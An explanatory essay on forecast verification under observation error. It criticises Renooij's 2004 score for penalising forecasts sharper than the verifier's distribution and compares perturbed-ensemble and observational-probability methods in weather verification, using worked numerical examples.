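# Should a probability forecast be penalised for being more precise than the evidence used to check it?

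## Scoring a forecast when the outcome is itself uncertain

Forecast verification means judging forecasts by comparing them with what happened. Meteorologists developed much of it, but it applies equally to elections, share prices or the course of an illness. Verifiers usually give a probability forecast a score, which is a number calculated from the stated probability and the outcome. The standard scores assume that verifiers know the outcome, but in many fields they have only a measurement, which may be wrong.

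Renooij, in *Forecast Verification and the Uncertain Truth*, gives the example of a disease that doctors can follow only through tests and cannot truly verify until after the patient's death. In an invented numerical case, a forecaster gives a 99% probability that the disease will have spread by spring. In spring a test comes back positive. Given what the doctors know about the test and the disease, that result makes it 90% probable that the disease has spread, so they are less certain after the test than the forecaster was before it.

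Renooij argues that the forecast should lose marks for those extra nine points of confidence, because the tests are too uncertain for anyone to check whether the forecaster was right to be so sure. She proposed a score that penalises forecasts sharper than the verifier's own distribution. The opposing view is that the forecast was about the disease, not the test. A forecaster who has seen a scan that the doctors have not seen may be right to say 99%, and marking him down would penalise him for information the doctors lack. Ferro (2017), in *Measuring forecast performance in the presence of observation error*, gives a related warning about ordinary scores. When calculated from erroneous observations, they favour good forecasts of the observations over good forecasts of the truth, so they can rank the worse forecaster of the truth higher.

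The problem is common. *Incorporating misclassification error in skill assessment* deals with pilots' reports of icing and with tornado spotting, where observers sometimes misclassify what happened. Most verifiers ignore such errors, as the World Meteorological Organization's WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research acknowledges in its online guide. The group says they can get away with it if the observation errors are much smaller than the expected forecast error, but this condition is harder to meet as forecasts improve. Bessac and Naveau (2021), in *Forecast score distributions with imperfect observations*, point out that observation error can matter more at short range, where forecast error is smaller. The group also says that even skewed or sparse data can give a good idea of which forecast product is better, though Ferro warns that they can also give the wrong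 idea.

Forecast verifiers still have to work with uncertain outcomes. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) scored forecasts against two reference datasets that disagreed. The paper describes one as probably closer to the truth, but it also reports scores that treat each dataset in turn as an erroneous reading of the other.

### From a reading to a probability

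The *truth*, $X$, is the actual value or outcome of what was forecast, which we may never be able to observe exactly. The *observation*, $Y$, is the measured value or outcome, which may differ from the truth. An *error model*, $P(Y \mid X)$, gives the probability of each observation for each possible truth. For a test of whether a disease has spread, it gives the probability of a positive result when the disease has spread and when it has not. The *verifying distribution*, $P(X \mid Y)$, is the verifier's probability distribution over the truth given the observation.

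Bayes' rule gets from the error model to the verifying distribution, but it needs one more ingredient, the prior probability $P(X)$ that the verifier gave each truth before seeing the observation. For a yes/no event, with 1 for yes and 0 for no:

$$P(X{=}1 \mid Y{=}1) = \frac{P(Y{=}1 \mid X{=}1)\,P(X{=}1)}{P(Y{=}1 \mid X{=}1)\,P(X{=}1) + P(Y{=}1 \mid X{=}0)\,P(X{=}0)}$$

In medicine, Renooij notes, test characteristics and incidence rates supply what the calculation needs.

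Suppose a test for whether a disease has spread is right 90% of the time, both when it has spread and when it hasn't. If the disease spreads in half of such patients, a positive result gives a probability of 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9 that it has spread. If it spreads in only one patient in ten, the same result gives 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.09) = 0.5. The distribution used to check a forecast therefore depends on the verifier's prior as well as the measurement, so verifiers with different priors would hold the same forecast to different standards. That distribution also leaves out anything that only the forecaster knew.

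Bessac and Naveau illustrate this problem with a continuous quantity. The truth follows a normal distribution with variance 2, and a forecaster issues exactly that distribution. Observation error raises the variance of the observations to 3. The forecast is perfect, but it looks overconfident because it is narrower than the distribution of the observations.

### The Brier and logarithmic scores

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed the score that now carries his name. In its simplest form, for a yes/no event, it is the squared difference between the forecast probability $p$ and the outcome $x$, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

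$$B = (p - x)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. Using a single squared error, a forecast of 0.9 scores 0.01 if the event happens. Brier summed the squared errors over all possible outcomes, as Renooij does, so his score runs from 0 to 2. For a yes/no event, the sum is exactly double the single squared error and ranks forecasters the same way, but anyone comparing scores across papers has to check which version each paper uses.

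The *logarithmic score* is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. With natural logarithms, a forecast of 0.9 scores $-\ln 0.9 = 0.105$ if the event happens. Lower scores are better. The score has no upper limit, and it is infinite if the forecaster gave probability zero to what happened.

Renooij criticises the logarithmic score for giving an infinite loss when an outcome assigned zero probability occurs, and for ignoring how the forecaster spread the rest of his probability. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, is more sympathetic on both points. An infinite loss is sometimes accurate, because a gambler who stakes all his money on the wrong outcome is bankrupt. In MacKay's view, the Brier score looks unfair when there are more than two outcomes. Suppose Brazil wins a football match for which one forecaster gave 50% to a win, 30%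 to a draw and 20% to a loss, while a rival gave 55%, 45% and 0%. The Brier score ranks the rival lower, although the rival gave the actual result a higher probability. This cannot happen with only two outcomes, since the probability of one fixes the probability of the other.

### Why honest reports win

A *proper scoring rule* is a score whose expected value is best when the forecaster reports what he believes. It is strictly proper if every other report does worse. For the Brier score the proof is short. Suppose the forecaster believes that the event has probability $q$ and reports $p$. His expected score is

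$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = q(1-q) + (p-q)^2$$

He cannot reduce $q(1-q)$, which reflects his own uncertainty. The remainder, $(p-q)^2$, is the penalty for misreporting his belief, and it is zero only when $p = q$. Exaggeration and timidity are penalised equally, since a report 0.1 above or below his belief adds 0.01. The logarithmic score is also strictly proper, but its penalty for misreporting has a different formula and rises steeply near 0 and 1.

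Some natural-looking scores fail this test. *Scoring Probabilistic Forecasts* (Bröcker and Smith, 2006) discusses the naive linear score, which credits the forecaster with the probability he placed on what happened. For a yes/no event, a forecaster who believes 0.9 and says 0.9 expects a credit of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If he says 1 instead, he expects 0.90, so he can raise his expected score by exaggerating.

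Bröcker and Smith argue that propriety matters regardless of anyone's motives, so it matters for a computer model as well as for a person who might misreport a forecast. An improper score can rank another forecast above a distribution $q$ even when the outcomes do come from $q$. They call this an internal inconsistency, and their argument does not require that a "true" probability exists.

Under a proper scoring rule, the ideal forecaster scores best in the long run, but *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) notes that different proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with infinite data. The choice of what to score against also matters. If the verifier uses the observation instead of the truth, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe about the observation, which is the basis of Ferro's complaint.

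### Sharpness with and without grounds

*Sharpness* is how concentrated a forecast distribution is, so it can be judged before the outcome is known. A forecast of 0.99 is sharper than one of 0.6, even if it turns out to be wrong. *Reliability* is how closely forecast probabilities match the frequencies that follow. If rain forecasts are reliable, it rains on 70% of the days that had a 70% forecast. *Resolution* is how much the outcome frequencies after different forecasts differ from the overall frequency. Usage varies, and *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) gives sharpness as another name for resolution. Treating the two as the same would make the dispute over extra precision hard to state, because a forecaster can be very sharp without distinguishing one occasion from another.

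Reliability and resolution both appear when one takes the average Brier score apart. Let $f$ be the overall frequency of the event in $N$ cases, $N_k$ the number of cases with forecast $p_k$, and $f_k$ the frequency of the event in those cases. Then

$$\bar B = \underbrace{f(1-f)}_{\text{uncertainty}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k N_k (f_k - f)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k N_k (p_k - f_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}}$$

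Despite its name, the reliability term measures how unreliable a forecast is, so zero means perfect reliability. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) showed that every strictly proper score splits into the same components.

If an event happens half the time, a forecaster who always says 0.5 is reliable but has no resolution, and scores 0.25. A forecaster who says 0.8 half the time and 0.2 otherwise, and whose probabilities match the frequencies, has a resolution of 0.09 and scores 0.16. Brier used actual rain forecasts as his example. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and the forecasts scored 0.19 on his scale, which gives twice the values used above. Forecasting 0.3 every time would have scored 0.42.

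If events happen 90% of the time and the verifier knows every outcome, always saying 0.9 gives an average Brier score of 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09, while always saying 1 gives 0.10. Neither policy has any resolution, and the extra 0.01 is entirely the reliability term, $(1 - 0.9)^2$. The logarithmic score penalises both policies far more heavily, with an average of 0.325 for always saying 0.9 and an infinite penalty for always saying 1. A forecaster who can tell in advance which occasions will be the exceptions, and says 0 on those and 1 on the others, is exactly as sharp as one who always says 1 but receives no penalty under either score.

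When the outcome is known, an ordinary proper score already penalises unjustified sharpness but not justified sharpness. Brier wrote in 1950 that a forecaster who puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them is "fooling nobody but himself". Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen (2017), in *Verification*, repeat a widely cited statement that the forecaster's goal is to maximise sharpness subject to calibration (also called reliability). That goal does not call for a separate penalty on precision. The case for one has to come from the verifier's uncertainty about the outcome, because a noisy reading can contradict a forecast of 1 whether the forecaster was right or only guessing.

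### An instrument that is right nine times in ten

A small invented example makes the competing proposals easy to compare. An event has a prior probability of one half. An instrument gives a reading of "yes" or "no" on whether it happened, and is right 90% of the time whichever outcome is true. Its errors are independent of the forecasts. The calculation used for the medical test gives a verifying distribution of 0.9 for yes and 0.1 for no after a "yes" reading, and the reverse after a "no" reading.

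Two people forecast this event. The certain forecaster always knows the truth, and gives probability 1 to whatever is going to happen. The cautious forecaster gives the true outcome 0.9 every time. There are four possible combinations of truth and reading:

| Truth | Reading | Share of cases | Verifier's probability of yes | Certain forecaster's probability of yes | Cautious forecaster's probability of yes |
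|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 45% | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| yes | no | 5% | 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| no | yes | 5% | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |
| no | no | 45% | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

The cautious forecaster always gives the true outcome a probability of 0.9, whereas someone who picked the right outcome nine times in ten would sometimes give it only 0.1. Every event the cautious forecaster gives 0.9 happens, so he is underconfident. He and the certain forecaster are both *better-informed forecasters*, meaning that they have information about the truth that the observation does not contain, but he reports less of it. In every row, the cautious forecaster is exactly as sharp as the verifying distribution, and the certain forecaster is sharper. In the tenth of cases where the instrument errs, both forecasters favour the true outcome and the verifier favours the false one, and the verifier cannot tell which cases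 those are from the reading alone.

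## Renooij's score for uncertain outcomes

Renooij published her score in 2004, in the proceedings of a Belgian-Dutch conference on artificial intelligence. It grew out of work on Bayesian networks, statistical models that calculate the probability of, for example, a diagnosis from the evidence a doctor has. The year before, in *Probabilistic Networks as Probabilistic Forecasters*, van der Gaag and Renooij had suggested judging such a network like a weather forecaster, by scoring its probabilities instead of counting its correct predictions. They used the Brier score, which needs a known outcome, and doctors often don't have one. Renooij knew of no method that allowed for this, so she altered the Brier score to compare the forecast with the verifying distribution instead of the outcome.

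### Scoring against a probability

Suppose a forecaster gives an event probability $f$, and after the observation the verifier gives it probability $p$. If the event happened, the squared error is $(f-1)^2$. If it didn't, the squared error is $f^2$. The verifier doesn't know which of these applies, so Renooij weights each by its probability:

$$p(f-1)^2 + (1-p)f^2 = (f-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The forecaster has no control over $p(1-p)$, which depends only on how uncertain the verifier is. He can reduce only $(f-p)^2$, which is zero when his forecast equals the verifier's probability. Renooij adds up the same expression for every possible outcome $i$:

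$$S = \sum_i \left[(f_i - p_i)^2 + p_i(1-p_i)\right]$$

If the observation leaves no doubt about the outcome, every $p_i$ is 0 or 1 and $S$ is the ordinary Brier score. Otherwise, $S$ is the Brier score the verifier expects the forecast would get against the true outcome, provided he thinks the forecast adds no information about that outcome beyond what he has observed.

The lowest possible $S$ varies with the observation. For a yes/no event it is 0.32 when the verifier's probability is 0.8, and 0.18 when it is 0.9. To make forecasts comparable, Renooij rescales each score so that 0 is the best possible result for that observation and 2 is the worst:

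$$\hat S = 2\,\frac{S - S_{\text{best}}}{S_{\text{worst}} - S_{\text{best}}} = \frac{2\sum_i (f_i - p_i)^2}{1 - 2p_{\min} + \sum_i p_i^2}$$

Here $p_{\min}$ is the verifier's probability for the least likely outcome. With two outcomes, the formula simplifies to $2(f-p)^2/m^2$, where $m$ is the larger of $p$ and $1-p$.

Renooij compares the two scores in an example with two outcomes and two possible observations. The first observation makes the first outcome 80% probable, and the second makes it 10% probable. She calculates the Brier scores as if each observation were the truth.

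| Forecast for the first outcome | Brier, first observation | Renooij, first observation | Brier, second observation | Renooij, second observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 1.28 | 1.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 1.62 | 1.58 |
| 1.0 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

After the first observation, the Brier score keeps improving up to a forecast of 1.0. Renooij's score is best at 0.8 and then gets worse, which is the penalty for extra precision. After the second observation, the two scores barely differ. (Her paper also prints 0.18 for a forecast of 0.75 after the first observation, but her formula gives 0.01, so this looks like a misprint.)

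The score penalises a forecast for its distance from the verifier's probability in either direction. When the verifier's probability is 0.8, forecasts of 0.7 and 0.9 receive the same penalty. In Renooij's disease example, the forecaster said 99% and the doctors put the probability at 90% after the test, so the forecaster's score is 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 2. A forecast of 81% would have received the same score.

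More strangely, the rescaling stretches the gap between a forecaster's score and the best available score most when the verifier is least sure what happened. If the test that is right 90% of the time is used for a disease that spreads in one patient in ten, a positive result leaves the doctors at 50%. Suppose a forecaster says that the disease is certain to spread, it does spread, and the test comes back positive. Before rescaling, his score is 1 and the best available is 0.5, a gap much smaller than the full range of the Brier score. After rescaling, his score is 2, the worst possible.

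### Renooij's defence of the score

Renooij acknowledges that her score is not proper, because a forecast scores best when it matches the verifying distribution rather than the forecaster's beliefs. She argues that forecasters would find this hard to exploit because they don't know in advance what will be observed, so they don't know which verifying distribution to copy. They also may not know whether they will be scored, or by which rule, which she thinks is especially likely when the forecaster is not human.

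She also has an argument that doesn't depend on what forecasters know. Her score penalises a forecaster for being more extreme than the verifying distribution, but the observations are too uncertain to verify that he was right to be so sure. In her conclusion, she suggests that a proper score that allows for uncertain observations may even be undesirable for extreme forecasters.

### What should a forecaster report?

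It's true that a forecaster can't copy a distribution that depends on an observation nobody has made yet. But he doesn't need to. For any forecast $f$, his expected penalty is

$$E\left[(f-p)^2\right] = (f - E[p])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(p)$$

where the average is over the observations he thinks might come. He can't affect the variance, so his best report is $E[p]$, his own expectation of what the verifier's probability will be. To work this out he needs the error model and the verifier's prior, but not the observation.

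With the 90% instrument, the verifier ends up at 0.9 after a "yes" reading and at 0.1 after a "no". If the event happens, his probability of yes will therefore average 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If it doesn't, the average is 0.18. A forecaster who believes that the event has probability $q$ should report

$$0.82q + 0.18(1-q) = 0.18 + 0.64q$$

This calculation follows from Renooij's formula, though she doesn't give it herself. To score best, a forecaster who knows that the event will happen should say 0.82, and one who knows that it won't should say 0.18. One who thinks its probability is 0.9 should say about 0.76. Only a forecaster who thinks it is 0.5, as the verifier does, loses nothing by being honest.

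Scoring against the bare reading with the ordinary Brier score also discourages confident forecasts, but less strongly. A forecaster who knows that the event will happen expects a "yes" reading 90% of the time, so he should say 0.90. *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) makes the general point that errors in the verifying data make scores favour more dispersed forecasts. Renooij's score has a stronger effect because it counts the instrument's error twice. The error makes some readings wrong, and the verifier then discounts every reading because it might be wrong. Scoring against the reading multiplies the forecast's distance from one half by 0.8, and Renooij's score multiplies it by 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

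A better instrument weakens the incentive to report a less extreme probability than one believes. If the instrument is right 60% of the time, someone who knows that the event will happen should report only 0.52. At 80% he should report 0.68, and at 99% he should report 0.98. In *Information Validates the Prior*, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2021) proved more generally that when two people start with different beliefs, each expects better evidence to bring the other's belief closer to his own, under some conditions on what counts as better. A forecaster who knows something therefore expects a good instrument to move the verifier's belief most of the way towards his own, and a poor one to leave it near the verifier's prior.

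The verifier's prior can matter a great deal. For the disease that spreads in one patient in ten, the doctors put the probability of spread at 50% after a positive test and about 1% after a negative one. Under the unscaled score, a forecaster who is certain that the disease will spread gets his best expected score by reporting 0.45, which means saying that it probably won't spread.

Rescaling also removes the one case in which a forecaster did best by reporting his true belief. A forecaster who shares the doctors' prior of 0.1 should report 0.1 under the unscaled score but 0.24 under the rescaled one, because rescaling gives more weight to errors after a positive test, when the doctors are least sure. This problem does not arise for the instrument with a prior of one half, but only because the verifier is equally sure after either reading.

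### Forecasters who don't know the rule

Renooij's point about ignorance has some support. In *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) compared each forecast with a stand-in probability so that they could score forecasters before the outcomes were known. They proved that the squared distance from a stand-in is strictly proper if and only if the stand-in is unbiased, meaning it equals the event's true probability on average. Renooij's verifying distribution fails this condition. For an event with true probability $\theta$, the verifier's probability in the instrument example averages $0.18 + 0.64\theta$, which equals $\theta$ only when $\theta$ is one half.

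A slightly improper score can still be useful. Witkowski and colleagues accept that their own stand-in, an average of the forecasters' probabilities pushed towards 0 or 1, would be slightly biased in practice. A forecaster would have to know the bias to exploit it, which they call "perhaps unlikely". Their score on 98 questions from a geopolitical forecasting tournament predicted forecasters' accuracy on other questions almost as well as a quadratic score that used the real outcomes.

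The bias in Renooij's score is harder to excuse because it is large when the test is poor, and anyone who knows the test's error rates and the disease's incidence can calculate it.

A forecaster's ignorance of the scoring rule also doesn't protect the people who use the scores, because the inconsistency that Bröcker and Smith describe doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Suppose a developer keeps whichever version of a model has the best average score. If the versions have good information, Renooij's score will lead the developer to keep one that understates that information, even if the model has no access to the scoring rule.

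### Can anyone verify that a forecaster was right to be sure?

Renooij is right that, for a single forecast, the test result doesn't show whether the forecaster who said 99% had better information or was overconfident. But this is a weak reason for preferring her score, because a single forecast is hard to judge even when the outcome is certain. If a forecaster says 70% and it rains, the rain doesn't show that 70% was right. Bröcker and Smith say that it is "difficult, if not impossible" to evaluate a single probability forecast usefully, whichever score one chooses. And if the doctors can't tell whether the forecaster was overconfident, they have no more reason to penalise him than to praise him.

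Over a long series, however, a forecaster who is always right will agree with the 90% instrument more often than an equally confident one who is sometimes wrong. Ferro later showed how to use such a record to score forecasts fairly.

Renooij's score partly reflects this. The table gives long-run averages for five forecasters in the instrument example, using a single squared error and leaving out the constant $p(1-p)$. Rescaling would multiply every figure in the last column by the same number, about 2.5, so it wouldn't change the order. The fourth forecaster's mistakes are independent of the instrument's.

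| Forecaster | Brier score against the truth | Brier score against the reading | Renooij's $(f-p)^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always knows, gives the true outcome 1 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.090 |
| Always knows, gives the true outcome 0.9 | 0.010 | 0.090 | 0.064 |
| Always knows, gives the true outcome 0.82 | 0.032 | 0.096 | 0.058 |
| Gives one outcome 1 every time, is right nine times in ten | 0.100 | 0.180 | 0.154 |
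| Always says 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.160 |

The score clearly has some value. The forecaster who is always right scores much better than the one who is equally sure but sometimes wrong, and someone with no information scores worst. This supports Renooij's remark that an improper score doesn't make good results easy to get. It also counts against her claim that nobody can verify whether great confidence was justified, since her own score separates the two confident forecasters once there are enough cases.

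But her score ranks the three forecasters who always know the truth in exactly the wrong order. The certain forecaster makes no mistakes, yet his average penalty is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09. The cautious one knows just as much but forecasts less confidently. His penalty is 0 when the instrument is right and 0.64 when it is wrong, which averages only 0.064. More data wouldn't correct this, because these are long-run averages.

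Renooij calls her proposal a step in the right direction and suggests that using the new score together with the Brier score may give the most insight. Combining them wouldn't help in this example, because the cautious forecaster also has the better ordinary Brier score against the reading, 0.090 compared with 0.100.

### Repairing the score

*Properization* shows how to make any scoring rule proper, under some technical conditions. The verifier takes the forecaster's stated belief, works out which report has the best expected score under that belief, and scores that report instead. The forecaster then has no reason to adjust his forecast, because the verifier makes the adjustment for him.

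For the 90% instrument, this means replacing each forecast $f$ with $0.18 + 0.64f$ before applying Renooij's formula. The certain forecaster's 1 becomes 0.82, and his average penalty falls from 0.090 to 0.058. The cautious forecaster's 0.9 becomes 0.756, and his falls from 0.064 to 0.062, so the certain forecaster now comes first. However, the repair removes the penalty Renooij set out to defend, the one for being justifiably surer than the verifier.

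### Later use

Later uses and published criticisms of Renooij's score are hard to find. The score would have suited a study from her own university, *A Dynamic Bayesian Network for Diagnosing Ventilator-Associated Pneumonia in ICU Patients* (2007), in which Charitos, van der Gaag and colleagues built a network to diagnose a type of pneumonia that patients can develop on a ventilator. They stress that no test for this illness is reliable enough to serve as a gold standard. Even so, they treated the diagnosis in the medical record as the truth and used the ordinary Brier score, summed over both outcomes.

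Charitos and colleagues' new network, which uses a patient's history, scored 0.238 on average over twenty patients. An older network that uses only the current day's data scored 0.337. They warn that twenty patients are too few to show which network is better.

Renooij's score would probably have made little difference. The study doesn't report how often the recorded diagnoses were wrong, but suppose a verifier gave each a 90% chance of being right. Applying her rescaled formula to the published probabilities then gives about 0.24 for the new network and 0.32 for the older one. Under either score, more than four fifths of the new network's penalty comes from two patients. Specialists had diagnosed both with pneumonia, and the network gave each less than a 1% chance of having it. If those diagnoses were wrong, both scores penalise the network heavily for two accurate forecasts.

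## Weather ensembles: adding the error to the forecast or to the observation

Weather forecasters have two ways of allowing for uncertain outcomes, one of which closely resembles Renooij's. An ensemble forecast is a set of weather model runs, often about fifty, each starting from a slightly different estimate of the current weather. The forecast probability of an event is the share of runs in which it happens, and the spread of the runs indicates how uncertain the forecast is.

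A verifier who knows that a thermometer makes errors can account for them in two ways. The perturbed-ensemble method adds simulated errors to the ensemble runs, which turns the forecast of the temperature into a forecast of the reading. The observational-probability method leaves the forecast alone and replaces the reading with a probability distribution for the temperature. Only the observational-probability method penalises a forecaster for being justifiably more certain than the verifier.

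### Adding the error to the forecast

Saetra, Bidlot and colleagues (2002), in *Effects of observation errors on the statistics for ensemble spread and reliability*, examined the common finding that the ensemble run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) had too little spread, which would make its forecasts overconfident. Much of the evidence came from rank histograms. To make one, the verifier sorts the runs and the observation from lowest to highest for each forecast, then counts how often the observation lands in each position. If the ensemble is right, every position is equally likely. With 51 runs, the observation should fall outside the whole ensemble in 2 cases out of 52, or 3.8%. If this happens much more often, the histogram is U-shaped and the ensemble looks too narrow.

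Saetra and colleagues tried this on the Lorenz model, a set of three equations that behaves chaotically, as the weather does. They generated the truth themselves, so they knew it exactly, and made 60,000 forecasts in each experiment. An ensemble with the right spread gave a flat histogram, as it should. When they added random errors to the observations, the same ensemble gave a strongly U-shaped histogram, very much like the one from an ensemble with only a quarter of the correct starting spread. Adding noise of the same size to the runs made the histogram flat again. Reliability diagrams, which plot outcome frequencies against forecast probabilities, were much less sensitive to the errors.

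Saetra and colleagues then applied the method to real forecasts of ocean waves. In the three-day forecasts, more than 25% of the wave heights measured by buoys and platforms fell outside the ensemble. After they added errors of 12% of the wave height to each run, fewer than 10% did. The ensemble was still too narrow, but most of the apparent overconfidence had gone.

They found a similar effect for the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals. They used the *analysis* as the observation. This is a weather centre's best estimate of the state of the atmosphere, made by combining measurements with a model. At short range, 10–12% of the values fell outside the ensemble in most regions, compared with 7% in Europe, where the analysis errors were smallest. The number of outliers peaked about one day ahead, but this peak nearly disappeared once they allowed for analysis errors.

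The method depends on a good estimate of the observation error. In another Lorenz experiment, the observations were perfect and the ensemble was too narrow, but adding noise to the runs still reduced the number of outliers. Overestimating the observation error can therefore hide an ensemble's overconfidence. Some estimates for real observations were rough. For the time between wave crests, Saetra and colleagues assumed an error of one second, because the wave data had about that resolution and the buoy reports left out fractions of a second.

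### Replacing the observation with a distribution

Candille and Talagrand (2008), in *Impact of observational error on the validation of ensemble prediction systems*, proposed the observational-probability method and compared it with the perturbed-ensemble method. Their article replaced an earlier version, which the journal retracted (*RETRACTION NOTICE*, 2008).

In its simplest form, the method turns a reading of 20 degrees, with a standard error of one degree, into a normal distribution around 20 with a standard deviation of one. If the forecast was for the temperature to exceed 21 degrees, the verifier gives that event a probability of 16% instead of recording a "no". The Brier score is then the squared difference between this probability and the forecast probability, which is the $(f-p)^2$ in Renooij's score. The main difference is that $p$ here comes only from the reading and its error,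 without a prior.

Candille and Talagrand ran simulations to see how each method affected reliability, resolution and the ROC (relative operating characteristic) score, which measures how well the forecast probabilities separate the occasions when the event happens from those when it doesn't. They compared the results with those from ignoring the error and those that error-free observations would have given.

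| Method | Compared with | Reliability | Resolution | ROC score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbed ensemble | Ignoring the error | Better | No significant change | Better |
| Perturbed ensemble | Error-free observations | Unchanged | Worse | Worse |
| Observational probability | Ignoring the error | Worse | Better | Worse |
| Observational probability | Error-free observations | Worse | Better if the error is below a certain size | Worse |

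Tests on the Canadian Meteorological Centre's operational ensemble confirmed the simulation results for ignoring observation error and for using either method. Real data can't confirm the simulations' comparisons with error-free observations, because all real observations contain some error.

The reliability column matters most for the question of precision. Under the perturbed-ensemble method, an ensemble with the right level of confidence looks reliable. Under the observational-probability method, the same ensemble looks less reliable than it is, and even less reliable than it would if the verifier had ignored the observation error.

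The pattern is much the same for a hypothetical instrument that is right 90% of the time. The next table splits the certain forecaster's average Brier score into reliability and the remainder, which is uncertainty minus resolution. The perturbed-ensemble method changes his forecast from 1 to 0.9, the probability of a "yes" reading. The observational-probability method leaves his forecast at 1, and the verifier compares it with 0.9 or 0.1. The last column gives the total score of the cautious forecaster, who says 0.9.

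| What the verifier does | Reliability term, certain forecaster | Remainder, certain forecaster | Total, certain forecaster | Total, cautious forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores against the truth | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.010 |
| Ignores the error | 0.010 | 0.090 | 0.100 | 0.090 |
| Perturbs the forecast | 0 | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.096 |
| Uses a probability as the observation | 0.032 | 0.058 | 0.090 | 0.064 |

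The remainder in the bottom row is smaller only because probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 vary less than readings of 1 and 0. The forecasts haven't changed, but the smaller remainder looks like better resolution, which is probably why Candille and Talagrand found an improvement there. Of the three methods available to someone who can't see the truth, only perturbing the forecast puts the certain forecaster ahead of the cautious one.

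### Which spread scores best?

Most weather forecasts concern quantities such as temperature. The difference between the methods is easy to calculate when the distributions are normal. Suppose that, given the forecaster's information, the truth is normally distributed around his central forecast with variance $s^2$, and that the observation adds an independent error with variance $r^2$.

If the verifier ignores the error, the best variance to report under a proper score is that of the observation, $s^2 + r^2$.

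Under the observational-probability method, the verifier replaces each reading with a distribution around it that has the variance of the observation error, $r^2$. The variance of the readings the forecaster expects, $s^2 + r^2$, already includes this error. As under Renooij's score, his best report for any temperature threshold is the probability he expects the verifier to assign. Averaging the verifier's distributions over the expected readings gives a best report with variance $s^2 + 2r^2$.

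Under the perturbed-ensemble method, the verifier adds $r^2$ to whatever variance $f^2$ the forecaster reports. The total matches the variance of the observations when $f^2 + r^2 = s^2 + r^2$, so the forecaster should report the variance he believes, $f^2 = s^2$.

In this example of a short-range temperature forecast, $s = 0.5$ and $r = 1$, in degrees. The last column gives the probability the forecaster should state that the temperature will be more than one degree above his central forecast.

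| Method | Best variance | Value | Standard deviation | Probability of more than one degree above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbed ensemble | $s^2$ | 0.25 | 0.50 | 2% |
| Ignoring the error | $s^2 + r^2$ | 1.25 | 1.12 | 19% |
| Observational probability | $s^2 + 2r^2$ | 2.25 | 1.50 | 25% |

The observational-probability method therefore rewards a forecast three times as wide as the forecaster's beliefs. A forecaster who believes there is a one-in-fifty chance that the temperature will be more than one degree above the central forecast would score better by reporting a one-in-four chance.

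Using Bayes' rule, as Renooij does, would reduce this effect without removing it. If the verifier's prior is the local climate, with a standard deviation of two degrees around the seasonal average, the forecast standard deviation that scores best is 1.26 instead of 1.50. But the prior also pulls the best central forecast towards the average, so a forecaster who expects three degrees above normal scores best by reporting 2.4, and only a forecaster who knows nothing beyond the climate scores best by reporting his beliefs.

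### Better forecasts with worse scores

Talagrand, Candille and Descamps (2007), in *On Some Aspects of Validation of Probabilistic Prediction*, acknowledged a serious problem with the observational-probability method while Candille and Talagrand's article was still in press. When the forecast error becomes smaller than the observation error, performance measured by the Brier score can fall. They called this "perfectly conceivable, especially for short range forecasts".

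The normal example shows how it happens. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends the Brier score to quantities. For every possible threshold, it takes the squared difference between the forecast probability of a value below the threshold and the outcome, and then adds these up across all thresholds. It has the same units as the forecast, and lower is better. For a forecaster who reports his beliefs honestly, the expected score under the observational-probability method is

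$$\frac{2\sqrt{s^2+r^2} - s - r}{\sqrt{\pi}}$$

and under the perturbed-ensemble method it is $\sqrt{s^2+r^2}/\sqrt{\pi}$. The table gives the results for honest forecasters of different skill when the observation error has a standard deviation of one degree.

| Forecaster's standard deviation | Against the truth | Ignoring the error | Observational probability | Perturbed ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
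| 2 | 1.13 | 1.27 | 0.83 | 1.26 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

Under the observational-probability method, scores improve as the forecaster's standard deviation falls to about 0.58 of the observation's, then get worse as it falls further. Someone who knows the temperature exactly scores 0.56, which is worse than the 0.47 scored by someone whose errors are as large as the thermometer's. A weather centre using this method could therefore improve its model and get a worse score. This also happens when the verifier ignores the observation error, but only at a higher level of forecasting skill. It doesn't happen under the perturbed-ensemble method.

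### Forecasting reality or the observations?

Talagrand and colleagues also objected that perturbing the ensemble measures how well the ensemble predicts the observations, not reality. They conceded that their own method has the same fault.

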